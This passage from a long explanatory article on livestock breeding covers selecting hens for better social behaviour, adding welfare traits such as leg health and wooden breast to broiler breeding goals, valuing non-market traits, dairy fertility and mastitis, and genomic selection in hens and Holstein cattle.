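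Ellen and colleagues tested a way around the third problem over six generations, as part of a layer breeding company's normal operations. The candidates stayed in single cages, where staff could count their eggs. Their relatives, whose beaks were left intact, lived in ordinary battery cages, each with four or five siblings. The researchers chose candidates by how long those relatives survived.

In three of the generations the researchers also bred a line for low survival and a control line. Hens from the high-survival line outlived those from the low line by 26 to 29 days in all three. Compared with the control, they lived 13 days longer in generation 1, 12 days less in generation 5 and 19 days longer in generation 6. Ellen and colleagues consider the average in line with theory, which had predicted gains of one to five days per generation. The consistent gap between the high and low lines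 is good evidence that the method affects survival, but the comparisons with the control vary so much that they give little support to any particular rate of progress.

The predicted gains were small because the company had to mate its birds before most of the deaths among their relatives had occurred. Selection intensity was therefore between 0.09 and 0.52, whereas keeping the better half of a flock would give 0.80. The Purdue researchers could arrange breeding around the trait they were studying, but a company has to keep to a schedule and improve other traits.

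High-line hens were also less fearful than founder-line hens, both when young and as adults, and differed in how their blood handled serotonin, a signalling chemical that researchers have linked to feather pecking. Their relatives had fewer wounds on combs and toes. In the Purdue hens, by contrast, selection reduced fighting but usually left fear unchanged.

Researchers selected two groups of pigs for one generation, based on their social effects on pen-mates' growth. The offspring of both groups grew equally fast, but those from the group with more favourable effects bit each other's ears less and did less damage to tails. The researchers had taken steps to limit biting for the animals' welfare, and they suspect that these steps kept biting from affecting growth. If so, a breeder who looked only at growth records would have concluded that selection had no effect.

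### Selecting on behaviour itself

Selecting directly against feather pecking works, as the three-generation experiment described earlier showed. How difficult it is depends heavily on how feather pecking is defined. Heritability estimates range from 0.05 to 0.56, depending on what the observers count and the age of the birds.

The Purdue review raises a more basic concern, that a behaviour or hormone level may not indicate what the breeder thinks it does. In a 1979 study, a flighty strain of hens panicked when disturbed, but their heartbeats returned to normal sooner than those of a docile strain. The docile birds may have been too frightened to move, so a breeder who selected for calm-looking hens might have chosen the more distressed ones. Other researchers bred lines with high and low levels of the stress hormone corticosterone in response to social conflict, but the lines responded alike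 to non-social stress. A third study found that sitting and resting, which look like signs of a peaceful hen, were associated with lower productivity.

A cage's survival and egg production are also proxies for welfare, but a hen has fewer ways to score well on them while injuring others. They also reflect the victim's part in these deaths, which a record of pecking omits. Breeders who select by family don't need to know which hens do the damage, a question on which even experienced breeders disagree. Neil O'Sullivan, research director of the layer company Hy-Line, told the trade publication WATTAgNet that submissive hens often eventually attack the dominant one, typically around the time she lays an egg.

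### What breeding companies do now

Farmers keep crossbred hens, and gentleness bred into a pure line may not survive crossing, so a breeding company cannot count on seeing it on farms. Offspring of the Purdue line and a commercial pure line were closer to the commercial parent in aggression and mortality. The evidence for this is a personal communication from 1998, but later estimates support it. Ellen and colleagues describe two commercial crosses in which the direct effects on survival were almost perfectly correlated, while the social effects had a correlation of only 0.41. Crossbred hens also had larger social effects and died sooner than purebred ones.

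The solution is to judge each cockerel by his crossbred daughters, caged together. Layer companies already ran such tests. WATTAgNet reports that both Hy-Line and the Institut de Sélection Animale, part of Hendrix Genetics, place crossbred hens on contractors' farms in groups of 5 to 12 that share a father. Ellen and colleagues, several of whom worked for Hendrix, point out that these tests capture social effects even if the statistical model leaves them out. The companies may therefore have been selecting for better neighbours without intending to.

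The institute also houses large groups of untrimmed hens in bright light, much as Muir did, and uses the results to choose among their pure-line relatives. Both companies also record behaviour. In one test, staff note how hens react when a person enters wearing coveralls of an unfamiliar colour. O'Sullivan warns that hens can react strongly to strangers and still have perfect feathers, so a good result on one behavioural trait does not imply a good result on another. He says long selection in groups has greatly reduced feather pecking and cannibalism. He is describing his own company's product, but the testing he describes could well have had such an effect. His counterpart at the institute said the first aim was still the largest number of good eggs at the lowest cost.

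When WATTAgNet spoke to the companies, they still kept pure-line birds in single cages with filtered air, and O'Sullivan wanted any welfare law to allow this. *Efficiency of genomic selection in an established commercial layer breeding program* lists traits from three environments in one breeding goal: single cages, group cages and a "practical environment". The goal includes deaths in both kinds of cage and feather quality in group cages.

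*Genetic architecture of backfat thickness in laying hens* (2026) describes a more recent example, a pure line of Rhode Island Reds that the French company Novogen managed between 2017 and 2021. Most hens lived in group cages from 17 weeks of age, and some of the 2020 batch lived on the floor. At 64 weeks, after the hens had lived with others for most of a year, the company made a first selection and moved the chosen hens to individual cages, where staff recorded them until 90 weeks. The breeding goal included survival and behaviour as well as egg number and quality.

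These tests use small groups, but a growing share of hens live in barns with thousands of others. Breeders cannot easily tell which hens affect which in such a flock, and they have too few groups to estimate social effects. Ellen and colleagues saw two options in 2014: assume that families that do well in small groups will also do well in large ones, or track individual hens with sensors. Preliminary observations of the Purdue line in commercial floor pens suggested that its better behaviour carried over, but no one had yet run a selection experiment in large groups.

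### Fitting the hen to the cage

Some critics say that if hens suffer in a cage, farmers should change the cage, and that breeding hens to tolerate it makes a bad system easier to defend. A hen that no longer pecks her cage-mates still cannot dust-bathe or build a nest. Beak trimming is painful, but it at least leaves visible evidence that something is wrong.

Muir and his co-authors answer in the Purdue review that hens affect one another in all housing except solitary cages, and that isolation is itself stressful. Barns and free-range systems allow more natural behaviour, but their larger flocks carry a higher risk of pecking and cannibalism. On this view, less aggressive hens are better off in any housing, and breeding them matters more in better housing. Selection can also spare hens the pain of beak trimming. Kuo and colleagues found that pullets became less active after trimming, and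 that those that had lost half the beak fed less a week later.

The reply is strong for pecking, because no hen benefits from being pecked to death. It doesn't extend to every trait that makes hens easier to keep in cages, as the review concedes in discussing dust-bathing. Breeding hens that don't dust-bathe would save farmers the cost of providing dust and appear to solve a welfare problem, but the hens might still want to dust-bathe, and they would have lost a defence against parasites. The review also acknowledges that farmers might crowd gentler hens more closely together, and argues that a hen's greater ability to cope should not be used to justify extreme conditions. Selection by cage does not prevent such crowding, because it favours families that do well at whatever density the breeder chooses.

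## Health and welfare traits enter the breeding goal, 1970s–2020s

Selection by cage can improve behaviour that nobody has measured, but broiler breeders usually found a way to measure a fault and then added it to the breeding goal. Aviagen is the best-documented case, and its own staff wrote most of the documentation. Neeteson and colleagues, who all work there, write that breeding goals grew from one or a few traits in the 1950s to 30 or 40 today.

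### Finding a fault and a way to measure it

Breeders usually notice a side effect only after it has spread. According to Groen Kennisnet, they first have to realize that the cases are not a coincidence, and they get used to the change because it is slow. Ascites was appearing in broilers at low altitudes by about 1980. Aviagen began selecting against it in 1991, and the first results would have reached farmers about four years later.

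Breeders also need a sign of the fault that they can detect in live, young birds, because a bird that has died of ascites cannot be bred. Aviagen borrowed the pulse oximeter from medicine to measure oxygen in the blood. A low reading indicates that a bird is prone to ascites or sudden death. A hand-held X-ray device, the Lixiscope, detected tibial dyschondroplasia, a plug of cartilage in the shin bone that can be present in a bird that walks normally.

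| From | What Aviagen checks in broilers | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Deformed legs | Examination of every candidate |
| 1989 | Cartilage plugs in the shin bone | Hand-held X-ray device |
| 1991 | Heart and lung fitness | Oxygen in the blood |
| 2000 | Performance on less hygienic farms | Records of the candidates' siblings |
| 2008 | Sores on the footpads | Scoring of every pure-line bird |

The next step is to estimate how heritable the fault is and how closely it correlates with growth. *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines* (Kapell, Hill and colleagues, 2012) gives such estimates for three lines behind the Ross 308 and Ross 708. Most of the researchers worked for Aviagen. Staff with at least two years of training had examined the birds by eye at five weeks of age, and one staff member did the job from 1965 to 2012. Hock burn, in the last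 row, is a sore that wet litter causes on the back of the leg.

| Fault, 2007–2010 | Birds affected | Heritability | Genetic correlation with weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformed long bones | 8.6–12.9% | 0.04–0.07 | 0.09–0.25 |
| Crooked toes | 0.6–2.6% | 0.01–0.10 | 0.13–0.16 |
| Cartilage plugs | 4.6–8.0% | 0.10–0.27 | 0.16–0.22 |
| Hock burn | 4.0–12.2% | 0.06–0.09 | 0.24–0.37 |

All the correlations are unfavourable, and most of the heritabilities are very low. The prevalence figures for cartilage plugs are probably too low, because staff mostly X-rayed males that had already passed the other leg checks.

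### A cut-off beside the index

Aviagen uses these records to include leg health in the index and to exclude from breeding any bird with a leg defect, however good the rest of its record. This exclusion rule is a minimum standard of the kind that Hazel and Lush compared with the index. The rule is old; Aviagen's *Decades of Breeding for Welfare and Sustainability* (2023) lists freedom from leg defects as an aim of the 1960s.

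Such a cut-off achieves more when the defect is common. Suppose 30% of a flock have deformed legs and none of the chosen parents do. The parents are then 30 percentage points better than the flock, and with a heritability of 0.05 the breeder's equation predicts an improvement of 1.5 points in the next generation. In one of the three Aviagen lines, 8.6% of the birds had deformed legs, so the same rule would bring an improvement of only about 0.4 points. In that line, 0.6% of the birds had crooked toes, with a heritability of about 0.02. Rejecting all of them as parents would prevent the defect in about one bird in 10,000 in the next generation.

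Selection for weight works against the cut-off. If a breeder selected only on weight, keeping the heaviest fifth of that line, deformed legs would increase by about 1.2 points per generation, according to the formula for correlated response. Aviagen's lines gained 34 to 39 grams a year between 1985 and 2010, roughly 40% of what selection on weight alone could have produced, so a more realistic estimate is about 0.5 points. By these estimates, the cut-off would barely hold the defect steady. Mercer and Hill, who studied the same lines in 1984, similarly predicted that programmes that selected for weight would at best keep leg defects at their current level.

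The lines did better than that, with deformed long bones declining by 0.6 to 0.9 points a year over the 25 years. One reason is that staff also considered each bird's relatives. From the early 1980s, computers were powerful enough to estimate a bird's breeding value from the records of all its relatives at once, so a breeder could reject a sound bird whose siblings were lame.

Another likely reason is that staff began counting milder cases. Crooked toes declined by 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points a year in the decade after 1986, which implies that at least 12% of birds had them at the start. Yet Mercer and Hill had found them in only 3 to 5% of birds in the same lines two years earlier. Counting milder cases raises the recorded rate of a defect and gives the breeder more cases to select against. The improvement was still real, since by 2010 the rate was below that of 1984 even with milder cases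 included.

### How much weight welfare gets

In 2013 Hiemstra and Ten Napel finished a study of the three companies that dominate broiler breeding worldwide, and the European Commission (2016) published a summary. Welfare traits together had 18% to 33% of the weight in the breeding goal, depending on the company. Neeteson and colleagues report that their share has since risen in the Ross 308.

A trait's share of the index weight does not by itself determine how much the trait improves. In the invented flock used earlier to explain the index, leg soundness had half of the weight and still declined. The companies told the researchers that they set their weights to keep welfare at its current level or improve it slightly.

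The study found that the genetic correlations between welfare and production traits all lay between −0.30 and +0.30, and concluded that breeders could improve both. If two traits are unrelated, a quarter of the birds have above-average breeding values for both. With an unfavourable correlation of 0.30, a fifth still do, which is plenty when a company keeps only a small fraction of its birds. But some estimates fall outside that range. The correlation for hock burn had already reached 0.37 in one Aviagen line, and Kapell and colleagues later found 0.48 for gait. At 0.48, about 17% of birds are better than average in both traits, so breeders can still improve both, though they give up more growth to do it.

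Hunger in the parent birds is hard to reduce by selection because companies want a big appetite at five weeks and a small one at twenty, and Neeteson and colleagues describe the genetic correlation between early and late appetite as very high. If it were 0.9, only 7% of birds would be above average for early appetite and below average for late appetite, most of them only slightly. A breeder could change the shape of the growth curve, but only with "very large sacrifices in broiler gain". Companies have instead crossed fast-growing male lines with slower-growing female lines, whose hens can eat closer to their fill, though they still ration the other parent birds.

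Competition also limits the weights. All three companies said they could improve welfare faster, but only by slowing progress in traits that earn money, and they feared falling behind their rivals. Feed makes up 60 to 70% of the cost of producing a broiler, so a company whose birds need slightly more feed can go out of business. No company can therefore safely be the first to put more weight on welfare, even if all three would be content to do so together.

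Hiemstra and Ten Napel doubted that inspectors could usefully supervise breeding goals, and the breeding companies hinted that they might move their pure lines out of Europe if anyone tried. The researchers preferred that slaughterhouses record welfare and publish the results by breed, so that companies would compete on welfare. Sweden and Denmark already scored footpads at slaughter, and severe sores became much less common there within about three years. Breeding doesn't work that fast, so farmers must have caused the improvement, probably by keeping the litter drier. Neither country sent the results to the breeding companies, which had to rely on customer complaints.

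### Relatives on dirtier farms

Aviagen tests siblings of its breeding candidates on less hygienic farms, a practice it extended to turkeys in 2010. The tests expose families with a weak gut or poor immunity, which strict hygiene would hide. The company breeds only from families that perform well on both the clean farms and the dirtier ones. In its lines, the genetic correlation between survival in the two settings ranges from about 0.45 to 0.9. At the lower end, the families that survive best on a clean farm are often not the ones a farmer would want.

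In *Breeding for better welfare*, Dawkins and Layton (2012) urged breeders to select birds under the range of conditions the birds will face on farms. In a 2012 paper on leg health, Kapell's group replied that selecting for welfare and production together was already routine.

Sibling tests cannot show which of two full brothers is better, because both have the same siblings. Even with unlimited full siblings, the accuracy of a breeding value cannot exceed 0.71. DNA-based prediction later eased this problem. A few test farms also cover only a small part of what birds will encounter. When Aviagen compared the bacteria on its turkey farms, the clean farms were much alike, but each less hygienic farm had its own mix.

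Genetic correlations can change with the environment. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* (Oltenacu and Broom, 2010) cites studies of dairy cows in which the genetic link between high yield and poor conception was significantly stronger in poor conditions than in good ones. If broilers are similar, a company that estimates correlations only on its best farms will underestimate the harm that selection for growth does on ordinary farms.

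By 2010, hock burn and footpad sores had become so rare in Aviagen's pure lines that staff could hardly select against them. The company then deliberately increased hock burn by adding fewer fresh wood shavings to the litter, so that it could breed for fewer sores in the birds' millions of descendants. Breeders told Hiemstra and Ten Napel that welfare targets for pure-line farms could therefore backfire, because a manager could meet them by keeping the litter dry and leave the genetic weakness in place. This argument suits companies that want to avoid inspections, but it is sound. Beak trimming hid pecking from egg breeders in the same way.

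### Company trends and slaughterhouse records

Neeteson and colleagues' main evidence for balanced breeding is a set of estimated breeding values for broilers hatched from 2005 to 2022. Within any one year, heavier birds tend to have weaker legs, less oxygen in the blood, poorer survival and more crooked toes. Over the 18 years, however, the averages for weight and all four health traits improved together. Both findings can be true because the correlation describes differences among birds of the same generation, while the trend depends on which of those birds the company chose as parents.

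The company produced these estimates with its own statistical model. Even the data showing steady improvement in the Ross 308's gait come from an Aviagen trial farm. Raw records are also hard to interpret. Cartilage plugs seemed to increase in 2007, when staff got a better X-ray device. Leg deformities peaked around 2003, when the company reduced the phosphorus in the feed and changed how staff recorded defects.

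Scores assigned relative to the current flock cannot show a trend. *Genetic basis of leg health and its relationship with body weight* (Kapell, Hocking and colleagues, 2017) describes how Aviagen's staff score the gait of turkeys from 1 to 5. They watch about 30 birds to see what is normal for the flock, then aim to give a 3 to nearly half of the birds and each extreme score to 5 to 7%. This works well for choosing parents, but the average is always about 3, whether turkeys in general are walking better or worse.

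Canadian slaughterhouse data provide an independent check, because government inspectors record why they reject carcasses. In 1999 they rejected 38.0 per 10,000 for ascites, according to the monthly report *Condemned per 10,000 Slaughtered*. The rate was 26.0 in the *Annual Report 2001* and 16.2 in the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Annual Report 2003*. Rejections for bowed or splayed legs fell by a larger proportion, from 4.8 per 10,000 in 1999 to 0.2 in 2007, according to Kapell and colleagues. Slaughter weights rose slightly over the period.

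These trends agree with Aviagen's account but do not show how much of the improvement came from breeding. In 2003 the rate for ascites was 37.0 in Alberta and 6.4 in the Atlantic provinces, although a few companies bred nearly all the birds. Altitude probably explains part of the gap. Leg rejections were nine times as common in British Columbia as in Quebec, even though Quebec's birds were much heavier. The provinces must therefore differ in how farmers keep the birds or how inspectors judge them. The categories also changed, and from 2009 Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Consolidation of conditions from 2008 to 2009* lists only "leg conditions" and "abdominal oedema".

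*Welfare of broilers on farm*, a 2023 opinion from the European Food Safety Authority, points out a more serious limitation, which is that inspectors reject only the worst cases. The Canadian rate for deformed legs was 0.2 per 10,000 in 2007. In the three years from October 2007, Aviagen's staff found deformed long bones in about one in ten of the company's pure-line birds. The two groups were judging different birds by different standards, but the rates differ by a factor of several thousand, so the slaughterhouse figures are almost useless for estimating how many live birds have bad legs.

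Ascites has not disappeared either, although Hiemstra and Ten Napel reported that it no longer occurred at a problematic rate. *Enhancing the value of meat inspection records for broiler health and welfare* covers 77.6 million broilers that one company slaughtered in nine sample months between 2015 and 2017. It reports that 0.49% of them were rejected for ascites, a higher rate than Canada's in 1999.

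Two other comparisons favour the breeders. In Dutch industry statistics, the share of broilers that survived to slaughter rose from 94.8% in 1986 to 96.3% in 2009, while the birds became heavier. Fleming and colleagues compared three modern Aviagen lines with unselected flocks from 1972 and found that the modern birds died no more often and generally had better legs. Havenstein's comparison of 1991 broilers with a 1957 strain had found the opposite. Since the 1980s, breeders have probably undone a good part of the damage to legs, though it is uncertain how much of the improvement is genetic. For turkeys, Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*, still recommend more emphasis on leg health and less on weight gain, about fifty years after Aviagen began selecting turkeys on gait.

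### Wooden breast

By the 2010s, broiler companies were selecting on dozens of traits, including many for health. Then processors began finding breast fillets that were abnormally hard and pale, a condition they called wooden breast. Others had white stripes of fat, or fibres that separated like spaghetti. Breeders had been selecting for more breast meat for decades. None of their health traits covered the condition of the muscle, which shows that a broad breeding goal can still miss faults that breeders don't yet know about.

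Aviagen followed the same steps for wooden breast and white striping. Staff can feel wooden breast in a live bird but can see white striping only after slaughter. Neeteson and colleagues give heritabilities of 0.02 to 0.10 for wooden breast and 0.19 to 0.34 for white striping, with low to moderate genetic correlations with weight and breast yield. They cite a study in which selection increased breast yield by 1.2% and reduced wooden breast by 9.2% in relative terms. They attribute most of the improvement on farms to better feeding and handling.

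They conclude from the low heritabilities that causes other than genes matter most. That fits wooden breast better than white striping, which at the upper estimate is about as heritable as body weight. Even for wooden breast, the conclusion needs care, because heritability concerns only the differences among birds. If every bird in the flock has a huge breast, and huge breasts are prone to the disease, the shared genes for breast size contribute nothing to the disease's heritability. A disease can therefore have a low heritability now even if past selection caused it.

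Companies had a strong reason to respond to wooden breast because it spoils meat they want to sell. They might have taken much longer to address a fault that caused the bird discomfort but didn't damage the meat. Hiemstra and Ten Napel found that breeding companies thought of welfare largely as low mortality and the absence of abnormalities that hamper production.

### Valuing traits without a market price

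Hazel's method gives weight to a trait only if the trait changes the farmer's profit. In 2000, Olesen and colleagues proposed that breeders weight each trait by the sum of its market value and its non-market value. The non-market value covers whatever people care about that the farmer is not paid for, such as an animal's comfort.

The first way to value a welfare trait is to ask people what they would pay to improve it. Suppose a survey finds that shoppers would pay 10 cents more per kilogram for chicken from flocks in which 5% of the birds are lame instead of 25%. On a bird with two kilograms of meat, that is 20 cents for 20 percentage points, so each point is worth a cent per bird. A breeder can use this value directly in the index. But people often say they would pay more than they actually do in a shop, and few of them know how bad a given gait score is. The method also measures how much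 buyers mind lameness, which may be very different from how much it hurts the bird.

The second way is to decide what change is acceptable and work out the price afterwards, as with a desired-gains or restricted index. Oltenacu and Broom describe a Danish calculation by Sandøe and colleagues for mastitis, a painful infection of the udder, over ten years of selection:

| Weight on resistance to mastitis | Milk per cow | Mastitis treatments per 100 cows |
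|---|---|---|
| None | +1,179 kg | +12.9 |
| Twice the weight on yield | +964 kg | −5.5 |

The second index gives up 18% of the gain in milk. For a herd of 100 cows, that is 21,500 kilograms of milk in exchange for 18.4 fewer treatments, or 1,168 kilograms per treatment avoided. If, for example, a case of mastitis costs the farmer the value of 500 kilograms of milk, anyone who prefers the second index is putting a non-market value of at least 668 kilograms on sparing a cow the disease. People who could never say what a cow's pain is worth may find it easier to choose between the two rows. The 1,168 kilograms is an average. Avoiding the first few treatments means giving up hardly any milk, and avoiding the last ones means giving up much more, so a breeder should look at several indices between these two.

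Some neglected traits have enough market value to justify adding them to an index without assigning them a non-market value. British researchers calculated that adding mastitis and fertility to the national dairy index, which had left out their market value, could increase economic gain by up to 80% compared with selecting for milk alone.

### Fertility and mastitis in dairy cows

Dairy cattle provide the best public record, because farmers and national organizations, rather than a few private companies, keep the data. In the United Kingdom, the share of cows that became pregnant at the first insemination fell from 56% in 1975–1982 to about 40% in 1995–1998. In 143 American herds, inseminations per pregnancy rose from 2.0 in 1980 to more than 3.5 in 2000. US milk yield per cow rose by about 6,000 kilograms between 1957 and 2007, and genetics accounted for 56% of the increase.

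Genetic correlations between production and health were more unfavorable in dairy cattle than in broilers. In the studies that Oltenacu and Broom reviewed, the correlation of milk yield with mastitis ranged from 0.15 to 0.68, and with lameness from 0.24 to 0.48. Until the mid-1990s, most countries selected mainly for milk, its fat and protein, and the shape of the cow. The Nordic countries were the exception and included health and fertility early, partly because they had the records to do it.

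Sweden provides a nearly controlled comparison because its Holsteins and its Swedish Red and White cattle were bred under the same national policy. Fertility in Swedish Holsteins declined only about half as much as in Holsteins elsewhere, and in the Red and White breed it hardly declined at all. The two breeds differed because most Nordic Holstein bulls had fathers from abroad, where nobody had estimated breeding values for health or fertility. American exports of Holstein semen grew from about 400,000 doses in 1973 to almost 8 million in 1997, spreading genes selected under the narrow American breeding goal. A country that broadened its own index could therefore protect its cows only to the extent that it also controlled where their genes came from.

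In Norway, vets treated 0.15 cases of mastitis per cow per year in 1975, 0.44 in 1994 and 0.23 in 2002. Selection can hardly explain most of the decline after 1994, although Oltenacu and Broom present it as a success for selection. The rate fell by 21 treatments per 100 cows in eight years, whereas the Danish calculation predicts a fall of 5.5 in ten years, even with double weight on mastitis. Norwegian farmers must also have changed how they kept their cows or how readily they called the vet.

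Other countries followed from the mid-1990s, when the decline in fertility had become hard to ignore, though the United States did not add fertility to its index until 2003. In the newer European goals, mastitis resistance received 10 to 30% of the total weight, enough to stop the disease from becoming more common.

Giving these traits weight in the index would not have been enough on its own, because they are so weakly heritable. The Nordic programmes judged each bull on more than 120 daughters. For a trait with a heritability of 0.03, 120 daughters give an accuracy of about 0.69, compared with 0.43 from 30. Breeders have to wait years while the daughters grow up and calve, to see whether they fall ill.

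## Genomic selection, 2001 onward

Until about 2009, a dairy bull was usually around seven years old before breeders had enough data on his daughters to use him as a father of bulls. Genomic selection predicts breeding values from DNA markers across the whole genome, so breeders can choose a bull as a calf. This makes selection faster, but a neglected trait benefits only if breeders record it and give it weight in the selection index.

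### Predicting breeding values from DNA

Animals of the same breed differ at many thousands of single letters in their DNA. Laboratories can read a large sample of these differences, called markers, from a little blood. Most markers have no effect themselves, but an animal usually inherits a marker together with the genes next to it. A marker can therefore indicate a useful gene that nobody has identified.

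Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001), in *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*, showed how to use all the markers at once. Breeders now apply the method in five steps:

1. They build a reference population of animals that have both marker data and records of the trait.
2. From these animals, they estimate how much each copy of a marker variant adds to the trait or takes away from it.
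3. They read the markers of young candidates that have no records and add up the estimated effects. If a variant adds 2 grams per copy and a chick has two copies, that marker contributes 4 grams to the chick's predicted breeding value for weight.
4. They choose parents on these predictions, usually combining several traits in an index.
5. They record some of the new generation, add them to the reference population and estimate the effects again.

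Estimating the effects is hard because there are far more markers than recorded animals. Meuwissen and colleagues tested several methods on a simulated genome with about 50,000 effects. Ordinary regression could not estimate them all together. Keeping only the largest effects led the researchers to overestimate them, and the predictions had an accuracy of only 0.32. Predictions improved much more when they assumed in advance that most effects are small, which pulls every estimate toward zero. Accuracy rose to 0.73 when they assumed that all stretches of chromosome were equally important, which was far from true, and to 0.85 when they let some stretches matter more than others.

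Markers also distinguish full siblings, which sibling tests cannot do. Two brothers receive different halves of each parent's genes, and markers show which half each one received.

### Accuracy, waiting time and records

A breeder who wants progress per year has to divide the response per generation by the generation interval, L, which is the average age of the parents when their offspring are born:

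yearly response = i × accuracy × σ_A / L

Genomic selection can raise accuracy, shorten the generation interval (L), or both. It adds least for a trait like broiler weight, which staff can measure accurately in every candidate at five weeks. It adds more where a candidate's own record is missing or uninformative. For a weakly heritable trait, where a single record provides little information, the records of thousands of other animals compensate. For a trait that appears late in life, the breeder no longer has to wait for it to appear. Cocks never lay eggs, so Büttgen, Simianer and Pook (2025), in *Analysis of different genotyping and selection strategies in laying hen breeding programs*, see particular scope for shortening the generation interval on the male side. When a measurement requires a dead or sick bird, relatives can supply the records while the candidate stays alive and healthy.

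All this depends on having enough records. A standard formula, which Gowane, Hidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection*, use to estimate heritability, gives the accuracy as

accuracy² = N h² / (N h² + M)

where N is the number of recorded animals in the reference population and M is the number of chromosome segments that vary independently. Misztal and Lourenco, in *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, put M at about 15,000 for Holstein cattle.

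The table applies this to milk yield (heritability 0.35) and fertility (heritability 0.03). The last two columns compare the yearly response from choosing bulls by DNA at 2.5 years with the response from choosing them by the performance of 120 daughters at 7 years, at the same selection intensity.

| Cows with records | Accuracy, milk | Accuracy, fertility | Yearly response, milk | Yearly response, fertility |
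|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 1.3 times | 0.6 times |
| 100,000 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 2.9 times | 3.3 times |

With a million records, fertility gains more from genomic selection than milk does. With only 10,000, genetic progress speeds up for milk but slows down for fertility. The formula behind these estimates leaves out what parents' records contribute, so it understates accuracy in small populations, but the pattern still matters for any neglected trait. Fertility needs about twelve times as many records as milk to reach the same accuracy, and a neglected trait is likely to have fewer.

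### Side-by-side tests in laying hens

Wolc, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Response and inbreeding from a genomic selection experiment in layer chickens*, compared pedigree and genomic selection in a brown-egg line belonging to Hy-Line. They divided each family at random between two sub-lines and selected both on the same index of 16 traits. In the pedigree sub-line, they chose 60 cocks and 360 hens from about 4,000 candidates every 56 weeks. In the genomic sub-line, they started from 300 candidates of each sex and bred a new generation every 28 weeks. The reference population had 2,708 birds with marker data, along with records from 11,486 of their offspring.

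After three years, the researchers hatched and housed the two lines together. The genomic line did better on most traits, with about twice the response in egg weight and yolk weight. It did worse on saleable eggs per day of laying, which had risen in the pedigree line and fallen in the genomic one. Defects affected 5.7% of the genomic line's eggs and 4.0% of the pedigree line's. The genomic hens still laid more eggs in total, partly because they started laying at 141 days of age instead of 145.

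The schedule helps explain these results. The researchers selected pedigree hens after they had laying records, but genomic hens had to breed before most of their records existed. A hen also had to be laying to become a mother, so the short cycle favoured early layers on top of any weight the index gave to early laying. The experiment had only one line of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance. It also cannot show what happened to neglected traits, because none of the 16 traits covered bones, survival or behaviour.

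Hendrix Genetics ran a similar comparison in three lines. According to *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, the response was 21% to 62% larger with genomic selection. By the review's calculation, yearly progress would be five to six times as fast with two generations a year instead of one every two years. Wolc and colleagues measured a much smaller speedup. Their conventional programme already took only 56 weeks per generation, and they found the 28-week cycle impractical for a company because very young hens lay eggs too small to hatch good chicks. They recommended mating young cocks chosen by DNA to older hens that already have records.

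### Holstein cattle before and after 2009

Dairy cattle provide the largest test. *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals* (García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues, 2016) uses the US national database to compare Holsteins before and after genomic selection. The average age of the fathers of bulls fell from about 7 years to less than 2.5. Yearly genetic gains rose 50 to 100% for milk, fat and protein, and three- to fourfold for fertility, length of productive life and udder health.

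These last three traits are weakly heritable and had all worsened over the years. The fertility decline was at least partly a side effect of selection for milk, since *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports no decline in an unselected herd that the University of Minnesota kept under the same conditions as a selected one. García-Ruiz and colleagues found that the genetic trends, previously close to zero, had become strongly favourable.

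*Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit* (Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) gives figures that show where the faster genetic gain came from. Net Merit is the US index of a cow's lifetime profit. Yearly gain is the sum of the selection differentials for four kinds of parent (fathers and mothers of bulls and of cows), divided by the sum of their generation intervals.

| Holsteins born | Selection differentials | Generation intervals | Gain per year |
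|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | $845 | 21.0 years | $40 |
| 2011–2016 | $1,290 | 14.9 years | $87 |

Stronger selection contributed slightly more to the faster yearly gain than shorter generations did. In France, shorter generations account for the whole increase. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* that yearly gains in Holstein bulls rose by 33% while the generation interval halved, so the gain per generation must have fallen by about a third.

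García-Ruiz's comparison has no control group, and breeders changed the index during the same period. They had added fertility in 2003 and reduced the emphasis on yield, so the new weights probably account for part of the improvement. Genomic selection does not determine those weights. According to the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026), fertility has 2.1% of the emphasis in Net Merit and 5.6% in an index for grazing herds, although both indices use the same predictions.

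The Council also revised its fertility evaluations in August 2026. The earlier model did not fully account for how long each farm deliberately waits after calving before inseminating a cow, so it attributed some of the effect of that wait to the cows' genes. The genetic trend therefore looked flat or downward, but it rises under the new model. The revision alone moved the average young Holstein bull from 0.60 points below the breed's base to 0.67 above it. This supports García-Ruiz's conclusion that fertility was improving, but the three- to fourfold figure is now uncertain because her team used the older evaluations.

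### Stale predictions and inbreeding

Marker effects are valid only for animals similar to the reference population. In each generation, recombination separates some markers from the genes they stood for, and candidates become more distant relatives of the reference animals. In Wolc's simulation, accuracy began at 0.77. After eight generations over four years, it was 0.73 if breeders added new records every generation and 0.34 if they relied on the original estimates. In the real hens, marker predictions for the grandchildren of the reference birds were only about as accurate as pedigree predictions for the children.

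When genomic selection was new, many people asked whether farms could save money by recording less. In *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, Cole considers it now clear that improvement depends on continued recording, even with DNA from more than ten million animals in the US database. Updating the predictions with new records doesn't prevent every loss. *The long-term effects of genomic selection* describes a simulation of 50 generations in which accuracy, genetic variation and yearly gain all declined more than when breeders selected on the animals' own records.

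Inbreeding raises the chance that an animal inherits two copies of the same harmful gene. In theory, genomic selection should reduce inbreeding, because a breeder who can distinguish siblings genetically has less reason to keep whole families. Wolc and colleagues designed their genomic and pedigree lines to have equal inbreeding per year, but average inbreeding rose from 1.9% to 4.1% in the genomic line and from 2.0% to 2.7% in the pedigree line. These increases are roughly 1.0 and 0.3 percentage points a year, though the genomic line's yearly figure is rough because more than half of its increase came in the last generation.

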